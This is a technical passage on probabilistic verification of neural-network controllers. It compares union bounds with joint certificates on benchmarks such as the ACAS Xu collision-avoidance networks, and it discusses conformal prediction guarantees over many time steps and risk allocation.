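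| 0, left tilt | 83% | 225 s | 27% | 24 s |
| 1, right tilt | 55% | 225 s | 23% | 19 s |
| 1, left tilt | 36% | 117 s | 8% | 13 s |

The hull method was faster and more precise in all four cases, but even 8% undecided is far too much for most safety certificates. Part of the reason is that the experiments used a weaker stopping rule than the main algorithm does. They stopped when each undecided box was small, even if the undecided boxes together still held a lot of probability. The settings were also tuned on one of these four cases, which may make the results look a little better.

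### Splitting on neurons

BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras's program, picks a ReLU inside the network and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is not. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation.

A single split of this kind solves the cart's steering problem. If 1 − x₁ − x₂ is negative, the steering command is zero and the property holds. Otherwise, the command is exactly 1 − x₁ − x₂, and the property fails when x₁ + x₂ < 0.8 and the speed is at least 0.6. These inputs have a probability of exactly 2%. The linear bound was 20% without the split, and splitting at x₁ = 0.5 instead would lower it only to 10%.

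The braking command is already linear where its rule applies, so the same split is enough to determine both violation regions exactly. The joint certificate therefore equals the conjunction's true probability of 97.75%, compared with 97.5% from the union bound.

In a larger network, BaB-prob repeats the procedure. Each case fixes the signs of some neurons. The program computes linear bounds for the output and for those neurons, which turns the case into a polyhedron of inputs, and then bounds the polyhedron's probability. The cases don't overlap, so the program adds their probabilities. BaB-prob is sound, and it is complete for ReLU networks because they have finitely many neurons, and once the program has fixed every sign, the network is linear in each case and the bounds are exact.

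Wang and Tsiotras define their problem for a single half-space. This is less of a restriction than it seems, because a minimum can be written with a ReLU:

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

One can add a few layers to the network that compute the smallest margin, and check whether this single output is positive. The experiments don't test this approach. For the benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, they used one output condition picked at random from each problem.

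The table shows how many of these problems each tool settled within two minutes. To settle a problem, a tool had to determine whether the condition holds with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise. BaB-prob has two versions that choose neurons differently, and the table gives the better result.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
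| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| relusplitter (handwritten digits) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV did best on linearizenn and on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. On networks with hundreds of inputs, it often did no better than PROVEN, which computes a single linear bound in a fraction of a second.

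Network size also limits BaB-prob. On digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, it settled every problem, taking a quarter of a second on average. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, its better version settled 57% of problems.

The soundness proof assumes that the program can compute the probability of each polyhedron. In practice, this takes too long when there are many inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems that the program settled. This statistical guarantee may be somewhat overstated, because the program can check its estimate after every split and stop as soon as the result looks good enough, whereas the confidence formula covers only a single check. By the union bound, k checks could make the chance of error up to k times as large.

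When BaB-prob estimates probabilities by sampling, it seems to have little advantage over testing the network directly. If a network passes on 180 independent random inputs, we can be 99.99% confident that it is safe with probability at least 95%, and the test can cover all the properties at once. BaB-prob would have a clear advantage if it computed the probabilities rigorously, which may be feasible when the network has few input dimensions.

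### What a joint run costs

Computing these probabilities is #P-hard. Solving a #P problem means counting the solutions, such as inputs that violate a property, which is generally believed to be much harder than the NP problem of deciding whether one exists. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violations of a single property is #P-complete, and Boetius and colleagues conclude that probabilistic verification is #P-hard.

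Each certified bound in the union bound's sum comes from the same kind of problem as bounding the conjunction directly, so this result doesn't favor the union bound. The minimum of ten margins is still one number, so a conjunction doesn't belong to a harder class than a single property. The result also describes the worst case and, as Boetius and colleagues note, doesn't determine which problems can be solved in practice.

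The number of inputs is usually the more serious obstacle for methods that use boxes. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, 512 for nine, and about 10²³⁶ for a small image with 784 pixels. Good cutting rules avoid most of these boxes when only a few inputs matter, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes in their method still grows this way in the worst case.

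Splitting on neurons avoids cutting up each input, but it produces polyhedra, whose probabilities take a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues say this makes neuron splitting difficult to use in a probabilistic verifier. Splitting on inputs produces boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute, but there may be far too many of them.

A joint run also has to start from the network and the full list of properties. It cannot use a supplier's statement that one property fails with probability at most 0.1%, because that bound doesn't identify the inputs that violate the property. When an engineer adds a property, the union bound needs one more certificate, while the joint calculation has to consider the new property on every input it had counted as safe. If the verifier saved its boxes from the earlier run, it can keep the unsafe ones and check the new property only on the safe ones.

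Separate runs are also more informative when the result is bad. An engineer can't tell from a joint failure probability of 3% which rule the network breaks, unless the program records which margin was negative in each unsafe box.

The experiments with PV, BaB-prob and the hull method don't compare a joint run with a union bound over separate runs on the same properties, so it is unclear how much a direct calculation gains in practice. The double counting it avoids could be small compared with the probability that the tools leave undecided.

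A verifier can also combine the two approaches by grouping properties that are likely to fail together, bounding each group's failure probability directly, and adding the bounds. If there are two groups, and one fails with probability at most 0.3% and the other with probability at most 0.4%, all the properties hold with probability at least 99.3%. The sum double-counts only inputs that violate properties in both groups, and there are none if the two groups' input regions don't overlap.

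## How conservative is the bound on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks?

Double counting adds almost nothing to the union bound on the ACAS Xu networks, because nearly all the published properties concern different situations. A joint certificate can still be very conservative, because verifiers give only loose bounds on some of the individual violation probabilities. The certificate's usefulness also depends heavily on the assumed input distribution.

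### The networks and their properties

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft, called the ownship, on how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained neural networks to do the same job in less than 3 megabytes.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. N2,9, for example, is the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and the longest of the nine times. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs:

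- ρ, the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 60,760 feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, from −π to π (positive means to the left)
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, from −π to π
- v_own, the ownship's speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

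Katz and colleagues defined ten properties in 2017. The last column of the table gives the probability that an input lies in each property's region if all five input variables are uniformly distributed over their full ranges.

| Property | Input region | Required output | Networks | Probability of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,948; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | All 45 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
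| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC score not the highest | The 36 whose previous advisory was not COC | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score not the lowest | All but N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int from 700 to 800 | COC score not the lowest | All but N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | 0 |
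| 5 | ρ from 250 to 400; θ from 0.2 to 0.4; ψ within 0.005 of −π; v_own ≤ 400; v_int ≤ 400 | Strong right lowest | N1,1 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | ρ ≥ 12,000; θ ≥ 0.7 or θ ≤ −0.7; ψ within 0.005 of −π | COC lowest | N1,1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | Every input | Neither strong turn lowest | N1,9 | 1 |
| 8 | θ ≤ −0.75π; ψ from −0.1 to 0.1; v_own ≥ 600; v_int ≥ 600 | COC or weak left lowest | N2,9 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
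| 9 | ρ from 2,000 to 7,000; θ from −0.4 to −0.14; ψ within 0.01 of −π; v_own ≤ 150; v_int ≤ 150 | Strong left lowest | N3,3 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | ρ ≥ 36,000; θ ≥ 0.7; ψ within 0.01 of −π; v_own ≥ 900; v_int ≥ 600 | COC lowest | N4,5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each ACAS Xu network has to satisfy at most five of the ten properties, so a union bound for a single network has at most five terms. Four networks have five properties, and the others have fewer.

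Property 4 applies only when the relative heading is exactly zero. This has probability zero under any distribution with a density, so the property adds nothing to the sum even if the network violates it everywhere, and only a yes-or-no proof can give a meaningful guarantee for it.

### Yes-or-no results

Katz and colleagues proved properties 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 for every network they tested. They proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, but ran out of time on the other four and on property 7. They found a counterexample to property 8, and counterexamples to property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks they tested it on.

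A violation of property 2 is likely to lead to an unnecessary turn, not a collision. It occurs when the intruder is far away and slow, and the network gives "clear of conflict" the worst of the five scores.

The ACAS Xu benchmark in the verification competitions has 186 problems: properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, plus one problem for each of the other six properties. It was still in use in 2026, when, according to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers also tightened the checks on counterexamples. The input now has to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output violates the postcondition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's result that the property holds.

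For a union bound, only "holds" is a useful answer, since one bad input is enough to produce "violated".

### Which violations can coincide

Double counting requires inputs that violate two properties at once, and the table of properties is enough to check most pairs.

Properties 1 and 2 have the same input region, and a single input can violate both. This happens, for example, when the COC score is 1,600 and is the highest of the five scores.

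Properties 3 and 4 apply only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, while properties 1 and 2 apply only from 55,948 feet. Properties 3 and 4 also cannot both apply to the same input, because one requires a relative heading of at least 3.10 and the other a relative heading of zero. So on most networks, properties 1 and 2 are the only pair that can fail together.

The properties for particular networks add few further overlaps:

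- **N2,9.** Property 8 requires an intruder speed of at least 600, which rules out properties 1 and 2, and an intruder behind the ownship, which rules out properties 3 and 4.
- **N3,3 and N4,5.** Property 9 covers distances that none of the first four properties cover. Property 10 requires a fast, distant intruder, so its region does not meet theirs either.
- **N1,1.** Property 5 covers only very short distances and overlaps with nothing. Property 6 shares some inputs with properties 1 and 2. On those inputs, every violation of property 2 also violates property 6, because a COC score that is the highest cannot be the lowest.
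- **N1,9.** Property 7 covers every input, so its region overlaps with all the others. Its violations can coincide with those of properties 1 and 2.

Violations of two properties can exclude each other even when their input regions overlap, as with properties 3 and 7. A network violates property 3 by advising "clear of conflict" and property 7 by advising a strong turn. Because it issues only one advisory at a time, it cannot violate both on the same input unless scores tie. The same is true of properties 4 and 7. Katz and colleagues did not test properties 3 and 4 on N1,9, but the competition does.

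In the list of networks that Katz and colleagues used, every pair of properties that can coincide includes property 1; properties 2 and 6 never apply to the same network. They proved property 1 for 41 networks, so at most four networks can have any double counting. For uniformly distributed inputs, the double counting in each of those networks is at most 0.02 percentage points, because the region of property 1 contains only 0.02% of the inputs.

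### Violation rates for property 2

Property 2 has the most published measurements. Boetius and colleagues ran their branch-and-bound program PV on all 36 networks, with inputs uniformly distributed over the property's region. Within one minute on a ten-year-old desktop processor, PV proved upper limits on the probability of a violation that ranged from 0.54% for N5,3 to 5.18% for N3,6. It also proved a lower limit above zero for 30 of the networks.

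They compared these results with ε-ProVe, a statistical tool by Marzari and others that computes an upper limit at a chosen confidence, here 99.9%. PV reached a tighter limit within a minute on 16 networks, and on 13 of those it did so before ε-ProVe had finished. ε-ProVe had the tighter limit on the other 20. But its limits can be wrong, and the union bound gives only 96.4% confidence that all 36 hold.

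The statistical limits also vary between runs. For N4,3, the paper reports ε-ProVe limits of 3.61% in one table and 2.43% in another, at the same confidence, while the exact rate is 1.43%. For N4,9, the limits are 0.73% and 0.39%, and the exact rate is 0.15%.

On four networks, ε-ProVe returned a limit of 0.00% after one second, but this does not prove that the property holds. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in all but one of the 36 networks, so at least three of these four violate the property on some inputs, though perhaps very few.

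Li and colleagues tested their hull method on nine networks with Gaussian inputs and compared it with ProbStar. ProbStar follows sets of inputs through the network symbolically and splits a set whenever a ReLU can be on or off. It drops any branch with a probability below 10⁻⁵, and these branches make up the undecided probability.

The next table converts all the results for eight of these networks to violation rates. N1,6 is missing because Boetius and colleagues did not test it.

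| Network | PV after 1 minute (uniform) | ε-ProVe upper limit (uniform) | Hull method (Gaussian) | ProbStar (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,2 | 0.25–2.62% | 2.49% | 0.84–7.59% | 1.96–10.75% |
| N2,9 | 0.10–1.36% | 0.58% | 0.01–4.60% | 0.03–12.04% |
| N3,1 | 0.88–2.74% | 2.84% | 2.79–7.67% | 3.05–8.61% |
| N3,6 | 0.02–5.18% | 2.69% | 1.78–8.50% | 2.08–12.03% |
| N3,7 | 0.00–3.32% | 0.91% | 0.01–7.64% | 0.23–8.84% |
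| N4,1 | 0.04–1.56% | 1.16% | 0.00–3.83% | 0.10–8.50% |
| N4,7 | 0.56–2.90% | 2.58% | 2.07–8.66% | 2.08–12.15% |
| N5,3 | 0.00–0.54% | 0.00% | 0.00–2.66% | 0.00–4.60% |

The hull method gave a tighter upper limit on all nine networks and was faster on all nine when both tools ran in parallel. ProbStar proved more violations on eight of them, which helps narrow down the true violation rate, though a safety certificate needs only the upper limit. For N3,1, the two results together place the rate between 3.05% and 7.67%.

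The two papers define a violation of property 2 differently. Boetius and colleagues use the original definition, in which a violation occurs when the COC score is the highest. (Their formula takes the maximum over all five scores, including COC, so as written it can never indicate a violation. The maximum should be over the other four.) Li and colleagues write that an output is unsafe when the COC score is the lowest, which would mean the network advises "clear of conflict".

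Their results suggest that they actually computed the original property. The usual advice for a slow intruder more than nine nautical miles away is presumably "clear of conflict." If that advice counted as a violation, the violation rates should be high, but every upper limit from the hull method is below 9%. This is an inference from the results, so anyone reusing the figures should check the code.

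### Why branch and bound times out in one study and succeeds in another

Li and colleagues also tried a method they call "BaB", which they attribute to Boetius and colleagues. It ran for more than two hours on each of the nine networks without finishing. But Wang and Tsiotras, who were studying a different question, gave PV two minutes for each of the 186 competition problems, and it settled 172 of them (92.47%).

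In the study by Wang and Tsiotras, PV could stop as soon as both its limits were on the same side of the 95% threshold, which is easy to achieve for property 2. Boetius and colleagues proved a violation rate below 5% for 32 of the 36 networks within ten seconds, and for all but N3,6 within a minute.

In the study by Li and colleagues, the method had to continue until every undecided box had a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. When the hull method stopped on N2,9, 4.6% of the probability was still undecided, so there were at least 4,500 undecided boxes. The "BaB" method also always halved the longest side of a box, whereas PV, as its developers ran it on these networks, estimated which cut would improve the bounds most.

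The problems differed too. A violation of property 2 requires the COC score to exceed four others, but Wang and Tsiotras used only one output condition per problem, so they compared it with just one. Their 186 problems also covered all ten properties, not only one that most of the networks violate.

A time-out in the first study is therefore no evidence that PV cannot certify ACAS Xu, and the 92.47% figure in the second study does not mean that PV can compute precise violation probabilities in two minutes.

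On the same 186 problems, the better version of BaB-prob, which splits on neurons, settled 48.39%, and PROVEN, which computes a single linear bound, settled 10.22%. The small number of inputs probably explains PV's lead. Halving a box can tighten the limits on all 300 neurons, while splitting on a neuron fixes the sign of only that one.

### A joint certificate for N2,9

No one seems to have published a joint certificate for these properties. The calculation here is original and combines published bounds for N2,9, one of the four networks with five properties each.

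Boetius and colleagues give upper limits on the violation rates of two of the five properties. They found a rate of at most 1.36% for property 2 after one minute of computation, and at most 15.23% for property 8 after an hour. Katz and colleagues proved that properties 3 and 4 hold. For now, we assume that property 1 also holds, as it does on at least 41 of the 45 networks, and that the rate for property 8, like that for property 2, refers to inputs uniformly distributed over the property's region.

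For inputs uniform over their full ranges, the region of property 2 has a probability of 0.0198% and that of property 8 a probability of 0.1085%. As shares of all inputs, the two limits are therefore:

property 2: 1.36% × 0.0198% = 0.0003%
property 8: 15.23% × 0.1085% = 0.0165%

The sum is 0.0168%, so all five properties hold together with probability at least 99.983%.

This result means very little, because most of the certified safety comes from inputs to which none of properties 2, 3, 4 and 8 apply. The regions where they do apply are so small that a network violating them on every input there would still satisfy all four with probability 99.872%.

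A more informative choice is to draw inputs uniformly from the regions of properties 2, 3, 4 and 8 only. The region of property 2 then holds 15.4% of the inputs and that of property 8 holds 84.6%, while properties 3 and 4 are negligible. The sum becomes

0.154 × 1.36% + 0.846 × 15.23% = 13.1%,

and the joint certificate is 86.9%. The next table shows how it depends on the time spent on property 8, with the limit for property 2 fixed at 1.36%.

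| Time spent on property 8 | Upper limit on its violation rate | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 75.92% | 35.6% |
| 1 minute | 57.82% | 50.9% |
| 10 minutes | 34.30% | 70.8% |
| 1 hour | 15.23% | 86.9% |

The regions of properties 2 and 8 do not overlap, so double counting contributes nothing to this gap, and measuring overlaps or using Hunter's bound would not help. All the conservatism comes from the verifier's loose bounds. PV's lower limits are 0.10% for property 2 and 0.00% for property 8, so the true probability that all the properties hold could be as high as 99.98%.

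Almost all of the looseness comes from property 8. Knowing the exact violation rate for property 2 would raise the certificate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Property 8 is probably harder because its region covers every distance and half of each speed range. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample, so its true violation rate is above zero, but after an hour PV had not proved even 0.01% of the region unsafe. If violations are as rare as this suggests, random testing would give a much tighter limit. For example, 3,000 random samples from the region without a violation would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate at 95% confidence.

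If nobody had proved property 1 for this network, the bound could still include it by treating its whole region as unsafe. That would add 15.4 percentage points to the sum and lower the certificate to 71.5%. The sum would then count some inputs twice, because every violation of property 2 lies in property 1's region. Leaving property 2 out of the sum would raise the certificate to 71.7%.

Property 7 is the difficult term on N1,9. Its region is the entire input space, so its rate needs no conversion. PV's upper limit on that rate fell from 98.71% after ten seconds to 30.45% after an hour. The one-hour limit alone caps a joint certificate for the network at 69.55%.

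### One property across many networks

Adding PV's one-minute upper limits for property 2 across the 36 networks gives 90.1%, so a union bound would certify that the whole system satisfies the property with a probability of only 9.9%.

But the system uses only one network at a time. A random situation includes the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation, which determine the active network. No two of the 36 violation events can therefore happen together, and each network's violation rate must be multiplied by the probability that the network is active. If all 36 networks are equally likely to be active, the system's violation rate in the region of property 2 is the average of their rates, which is at most 2.5%. Whatever the probabilities, the system's rate cannot exceed 5.18%, the limit for the worst network.

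### Robustness around one situation

A different kind of requirement is that small changes to the input should not change the advisory. Boetius and colleagues studied this on N1,1 with 25 randomly chosen reference inputs, five for each advisory. They varied the distance to the intruder up or down by as much as 5% of its range, or about 3,000 feet, and the direction of the intruder by up to 18 degrees, and kept the other three inputs fixed. PV then bounded the probability of each of the five advisories.

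The experiment repeats one by Hayes Converse and others, whose tool SpaceScanner divides the input space into polyhedra by tracing how the network processes particular inputs. PV took 21 seconds per probability on average and 209 seconds at most, while SpaceScanner averaged 33 minutes on more powerful hardware.

The next table shows the results for two of the reference inputs.

| Advisory at the reference input | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
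|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC (third of five) | 91.7–91.8% | 1.3–1.4% | 1.9–2.0% | 2.1–2.2% | 2.8% |
| Weak left (fourth of five) | 83.6–83.7% | 5.4–5.5% | 2.6–2.7% | 4.6–4.7% | 3.5–3.6% |

For the COC input, robustness fails if the network advises any of the four turns. The upper limits for the turns add up to 8.4%, so the union bound certifies that the advisory stays the same with probability at least 91.6%. PV's direct lower limit is 91.7%. The network cannot issue two advisories at once, so the probabilities of the four turns add exactly, and the difference comes from the looseness of the verifier's limits and from rounding.

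The union bound works just as well for the weak-left input, although failures are very common there. The upper limits for the other four advisories add up to 94.7%, which leaves at least 5.3% for weak left, compared with a direct limit of 5.4%.

The result would be different if the four events were "this turn has a lower score than COC". If both left turns have a lower score than COC on some input, two of these events occur, even though the system issues only one advisory. Each event has a probability of at most 8.3%, because at most that share of inputs gives any turn a lower score than COC. The four probabilities could therefore sum to anywhere from about 8.2% to 33.2%, and the certificate could fall as low as 66.8%.

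Both descriptions of a failure cover the same inputs. The disjoint version is harder to verify because "the network advises weak left" means weak left has a lower score than all four alternatives. PV can handle this by taking a minimum over the scores. A tool that bounds one half-space at a time can only compare two scores, so it produces the version with double counting.

Somewhat surprisingly, the network advised "clear of conflict" on 84% to 97% of nearby inputs around each of the five weak-left inputs. Boetius and colleagues suggest that N1,1 may favour that advisory regardless of the reference input. Converse and others had reached a different conclusion, but each study used only 25 reference inputs, too few to conclude much about the network as a whole.

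### The assumed input distribution

All the certificates above depend on an input distribution chosen for convenience. For N3,1, PV proved that the network violates property 2 on at most 2.74% of the region with uniform inputs, while ProbStar proved a violation rate of at least 3.05% with Gaussian inputs. If both papers measured the same violation, these results can both be correct, but a certificate that the network satisfies the property with probability at least 97% would be valid for the uniform distribution and false for the Gaussian.

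The uniform distribution does not describe air traffic realistically. It makes every direction and heading equally likely, and the two aircraft's speeds independent. It also ignores the previous advisory, although an aircraft that has just received a "weak left" is probably in a different kind of encounter from one that was clear of conflict. The networks' training data is not public, so outside researchers cannot use it to build a better distribution.

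If the real density can be up to M times the uniform one, the certified limit must be multiplied by M. For N2,9, the limit of 13.1% reaches 100% and becomes vacuous when M is about 7.6. That margin is small for five inputs. If the inputs were independent and each had a density that peaked at twice the uniform value, M could be 32.

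## What happens when properties must hold over many time steps?

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and a single bad one can cause an accident. The union bound applies to time steps just as it does to properties. If a property fails at step t with probability qₜ, then

P(no violation in T steps) ≥ 1 − (q₁ + … + q_T).

Suppose a controller makes one decision a second, and each decision violates a property with probability at most 10⁻⁶. An hour contains 3,600 decisions, so the probability of at least one violation in that hour is at most 0.36%. This bound grows in proportion to the time. It reaches 3.6% after ten hours and 100%, where it is vacuous, after about eleven and a half days.

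The probabilities in this sum refer to the inputs the controller receives at each step, which depend on its earlier decisions. If the delivery cart brakes too weakly once, it will be closer to the obstacle a moment later. A limit proved for uniformly distributed inputs may be too low for the inputs that follow, so multiplying it by 3,600 does not give a valid bound.

### Violations that last

The sum is often loose because a dangerous situation lasts for many steps. A network that gives bad advice in one second will probably give it again in the next, because its input has hardly changed.

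Let N be the number of violations in an hour. The average of N is the sum of the qₜ. It also equals the probability that an hour contains any violation, multiplied by the average number of violations in the hours that contain some. Therefore

P(at least one violation) = (q₁ + … + q_T) / E[N | N ≥ 1].

If hours with any violation contain 20 violations on average, the probability of a violation in the example is at most 0.00018, rather than 0.0036. A certificate can use the smaller number only if someone has proved that the average is at least 20.

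Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, are more optimistic about the union bound. They argue that most practical planning problems are closer to the best case, in which violations never coincide, than to the worst, because a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others. They roughly approximate the violations as independent, which makes double counting negligible when the risks are small. This approximation may be reasonable for a plan with a few widely spaced steps, but it is less plausible for a controller that decides every second, and measurements later in this section are evidence against it.

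Testing whole simulated hours avoids the need to sum violation probabilities over time steps. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of hours contain a violation, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without one, or 10.8 million decisions. Testing decisions separately and then applying the union bound takes the same number of decisions, because the limit on each decision's violation probability is 3,600 times smaller.

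The whole-hour test is easier to pass, though. If the true violation probability is 10⁻⁷ per decision and violations come in groups of 20, the controller passes the whole-hour test about 95% of the time and the test of separate decisions only about 34% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Much of the work on guarantees over time concerns predictions. A robot moving among pedestrians has to predict where they will be over the next few seconds, and it needs a bound on how wrong those predictions can be.

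Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to build a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, explains that it works with any prediction model and any data distribution. It only requires the data to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information.

Suppose a neural network predicts a pedestrian's position one second ahead, and we have 99 recorded walks that we did not use to train it. We compute the prediction error on each walk and sort the errors. If a new walk comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. A circle with that radius around the predicted position contains the pedestrian with probability at least 95%.

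In general, with k recorded errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the radius is the p-th smallest error, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. Here δ covers the randomness of both the recorded sample and the new walk, whereas the sampling certificates discussed earlier treated these two risks separately. Sun also proves that if no two errors are equal, the probability of success exceeds 1 − δ by at most 1/(k + 1), so the guarantee is nearly tight for a single time step.

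Whole trajectories are exchangeable, even though successive positions within one trajectory are not. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, therefore use a set of complete trajectories to compute a separate radius for each future step. They combine the steps with Boole's inequality, so each of the T regions must hold with probability 1 − δ/T. For all 20 regions to hold together with 95% probability, each must hold with 99.75% probability.

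The robot then plans a path that stays clear of all the circles. The guarantee assumes that the robot's movements do not change how the pedestrians walk.

Dividing δ also increases the data needed. A 95% region requires at least 19 recorded trajectories, and a 99.75% region at least 399. With fewer trajectories, no recorded error is large enough to bound the region, so it becomes infinite.

### One error for the whole horizon

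Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the division by giving each trajectory a single error score:

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T)

Let Rₜ be the prediction error at step t, αₜ its weight, and R the largest of the weighted errors αₜRₜ. Conformal prediction gives a limit C that R stays below with probability 1 − δ. When R is below C, every error Rₜ is at most C/αₜ, so all the regions hold at once. This is the same idea as replacing several safety margins with their minimum.

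The weights are necessary because predictions get worse over time. With equal weights, the error at the last step would usually determine C, and the regions for the early steps would be far too large. Cleaveland and colleagues choose weights that sum to 1 and minimize the 1 − δ quantile of R. They fit the weights on separate trajectories, because computing C from the same data would break the exchangeability that the guarantee relies on.

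Tests of the method used simulated pedestrians and the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, both over 2.5 seconds. The table gives the share of test trajectories that stayed inside their regions at every step, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| | Pedestrians | F-16 altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 20 | 25 |
| Target | 95% | 95% |
| Union bound | 99.45% | 99.3% |
| Weighted maximum | 95.58% | 95.3% |

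The union bound's regions were much safer than requested, and therefore larger than necessary. For the pedestrians, we can estimate how much of this came from double counting. There were at most 646 calibration trajectories, so the 99.75% rule meant using the largest recorded error at every step. A new trajectory has about a 0.16% chance of exceeding that error at each step. These chances add up to about 3% over 20 steps, but only 0.55% of trajectories ever left their regions. By the formula above, the trajectories that left must have been outside at about six of the 20 steps on average.

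If the misses had been independent, about 3% of trajectories would have left their regions. Ono and colleagues' independence assumption is therefore a poor approximation at eight predictions a second. These misses are prediction errors, not collisions, but both persist for the same reason.

Cleaveland and colleagues report significantly smaller regions in both studies. The relative gain was larger for the pedestrians, which they attribute to large errors being more common in that study. A simplified case illustrates this effect. If the errors at all 20 steps always rose and fell together, avoiding the union bound would shrink each radius from the 99.75% quantile to the 95% quantile. This would divide the radius by about 1.5 for Gaussian errors and by 2 for exponential errors, which have a longer tail.

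Fitting the weights used 50 calibration trajectories in the pedestrian study and between 100 and 400 in the F-16 study. Fitting with more trajectories gave slightly smaller regions but left fewer for computing C, so the share of trajectories inside the regions varied more between trials.

### Scoring the whole requirement

A robot may only need to predict whether it is about to break a rule, rather than where everything will be. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements about how quantities change over time. Each rule has a satisfaction score, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the rule. For "stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps", the score is the lowest altitude over those steps minus 750.

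The direct method calibrates one number, the predicted score. It finds a limit C such that, with probability at least 95%, the predicted score exceeds the true score by no more than C. If the predicted score is above C, the method reports that the aircraft will satisfy the rule. The indirect method builds a region for each step with failure probability δ/200 and computes the worst score possible inside all the regions.

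In simulated F-16 flights, every flight that passed either method's check was safe. The indirect method gave more conservative scores. For 200 steps at the 95% level, it also needs at least 3,999 calibration flights, compared with 19 for the direct method. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues had 5,680, enough for both methods. In a second study, of a simulated self-driving car, they had only 200 calibration trajectories, enough for the indirect method to cover at most ten steps, so they used only the direct method.

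The direct method can also handle rules that are more complex than simple lists of conditions. One rule for the car required that if it drifted too far from the centre of its lane, it return within five seconds and then stay close to the centre for another five. The indirect method, however, lets an engineer see which part of the rule is at risk when it predicts a failure.

The 95% guarantee means that the method wrongly approves at most 5% of all trajectories, so the failure rate among approved trajectories can exceed 5%. If the method approves only a tenth of all trajectories, up to half of those could break the rule without contradicting the guarantee.

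### Dividing the risk unequally

Controllers such as the one for spacecraft docking divide a limit on total risk among their constraints. They can reduce the conservatism of the union bound by giving a larger share to the constraints that restrict them most. Control engineers call this risk allocation.

Ono and colleagues illustrate how to divide the allowed risk unevenly across time steps with a racing car that must have at most a 0.1% chance of hitting the wall. A good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where driving close to the wall saves time, and a wide one on the straight, where it wouldn't.

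Suppose the delivery cart has to pass a corner and then a wall, and its sideways position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the total allowed risk of 1% is split equally, with 0.5% for each place, the cart has to plan a margin of 2.58 standard deviations, or 25.8 cm, at both.

But suppose the shortest route passes the wall at a distance of 35 cm anyway. The risk there is only 0.023%, so the remaining 0.977% can be allocated to the corner. The corner's margin then shrinks to 23.4 cm.

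With two constraints, the gain from unequal shares is small because Gaussian tails fall so quickly that doubling a constraint's share of the risk barely changes its margin. The gain grows with the number of constraints. With 100, equal shares would require a margin of 37.2 cm at the corner, but about 23.3 cm is enough if the other 99 carry almost no risk.

Risk allocation cannot remove double counting. Suppose the cart drives parallel to a wall for 20 steps and its position error stays the same throughout, so it hits the wall at every step or at none. A margin of 23.3 cm would keep the true risk at 1%. Under the union bound, that 1% must be divided among the 20 steps. Since the cart keeps the same distance from the wall, the smallest share determines its margin, so equal shares are best. Each step gets 0.05%, the margin grows to 32.9 cm, and the true risk is only 0.05%.

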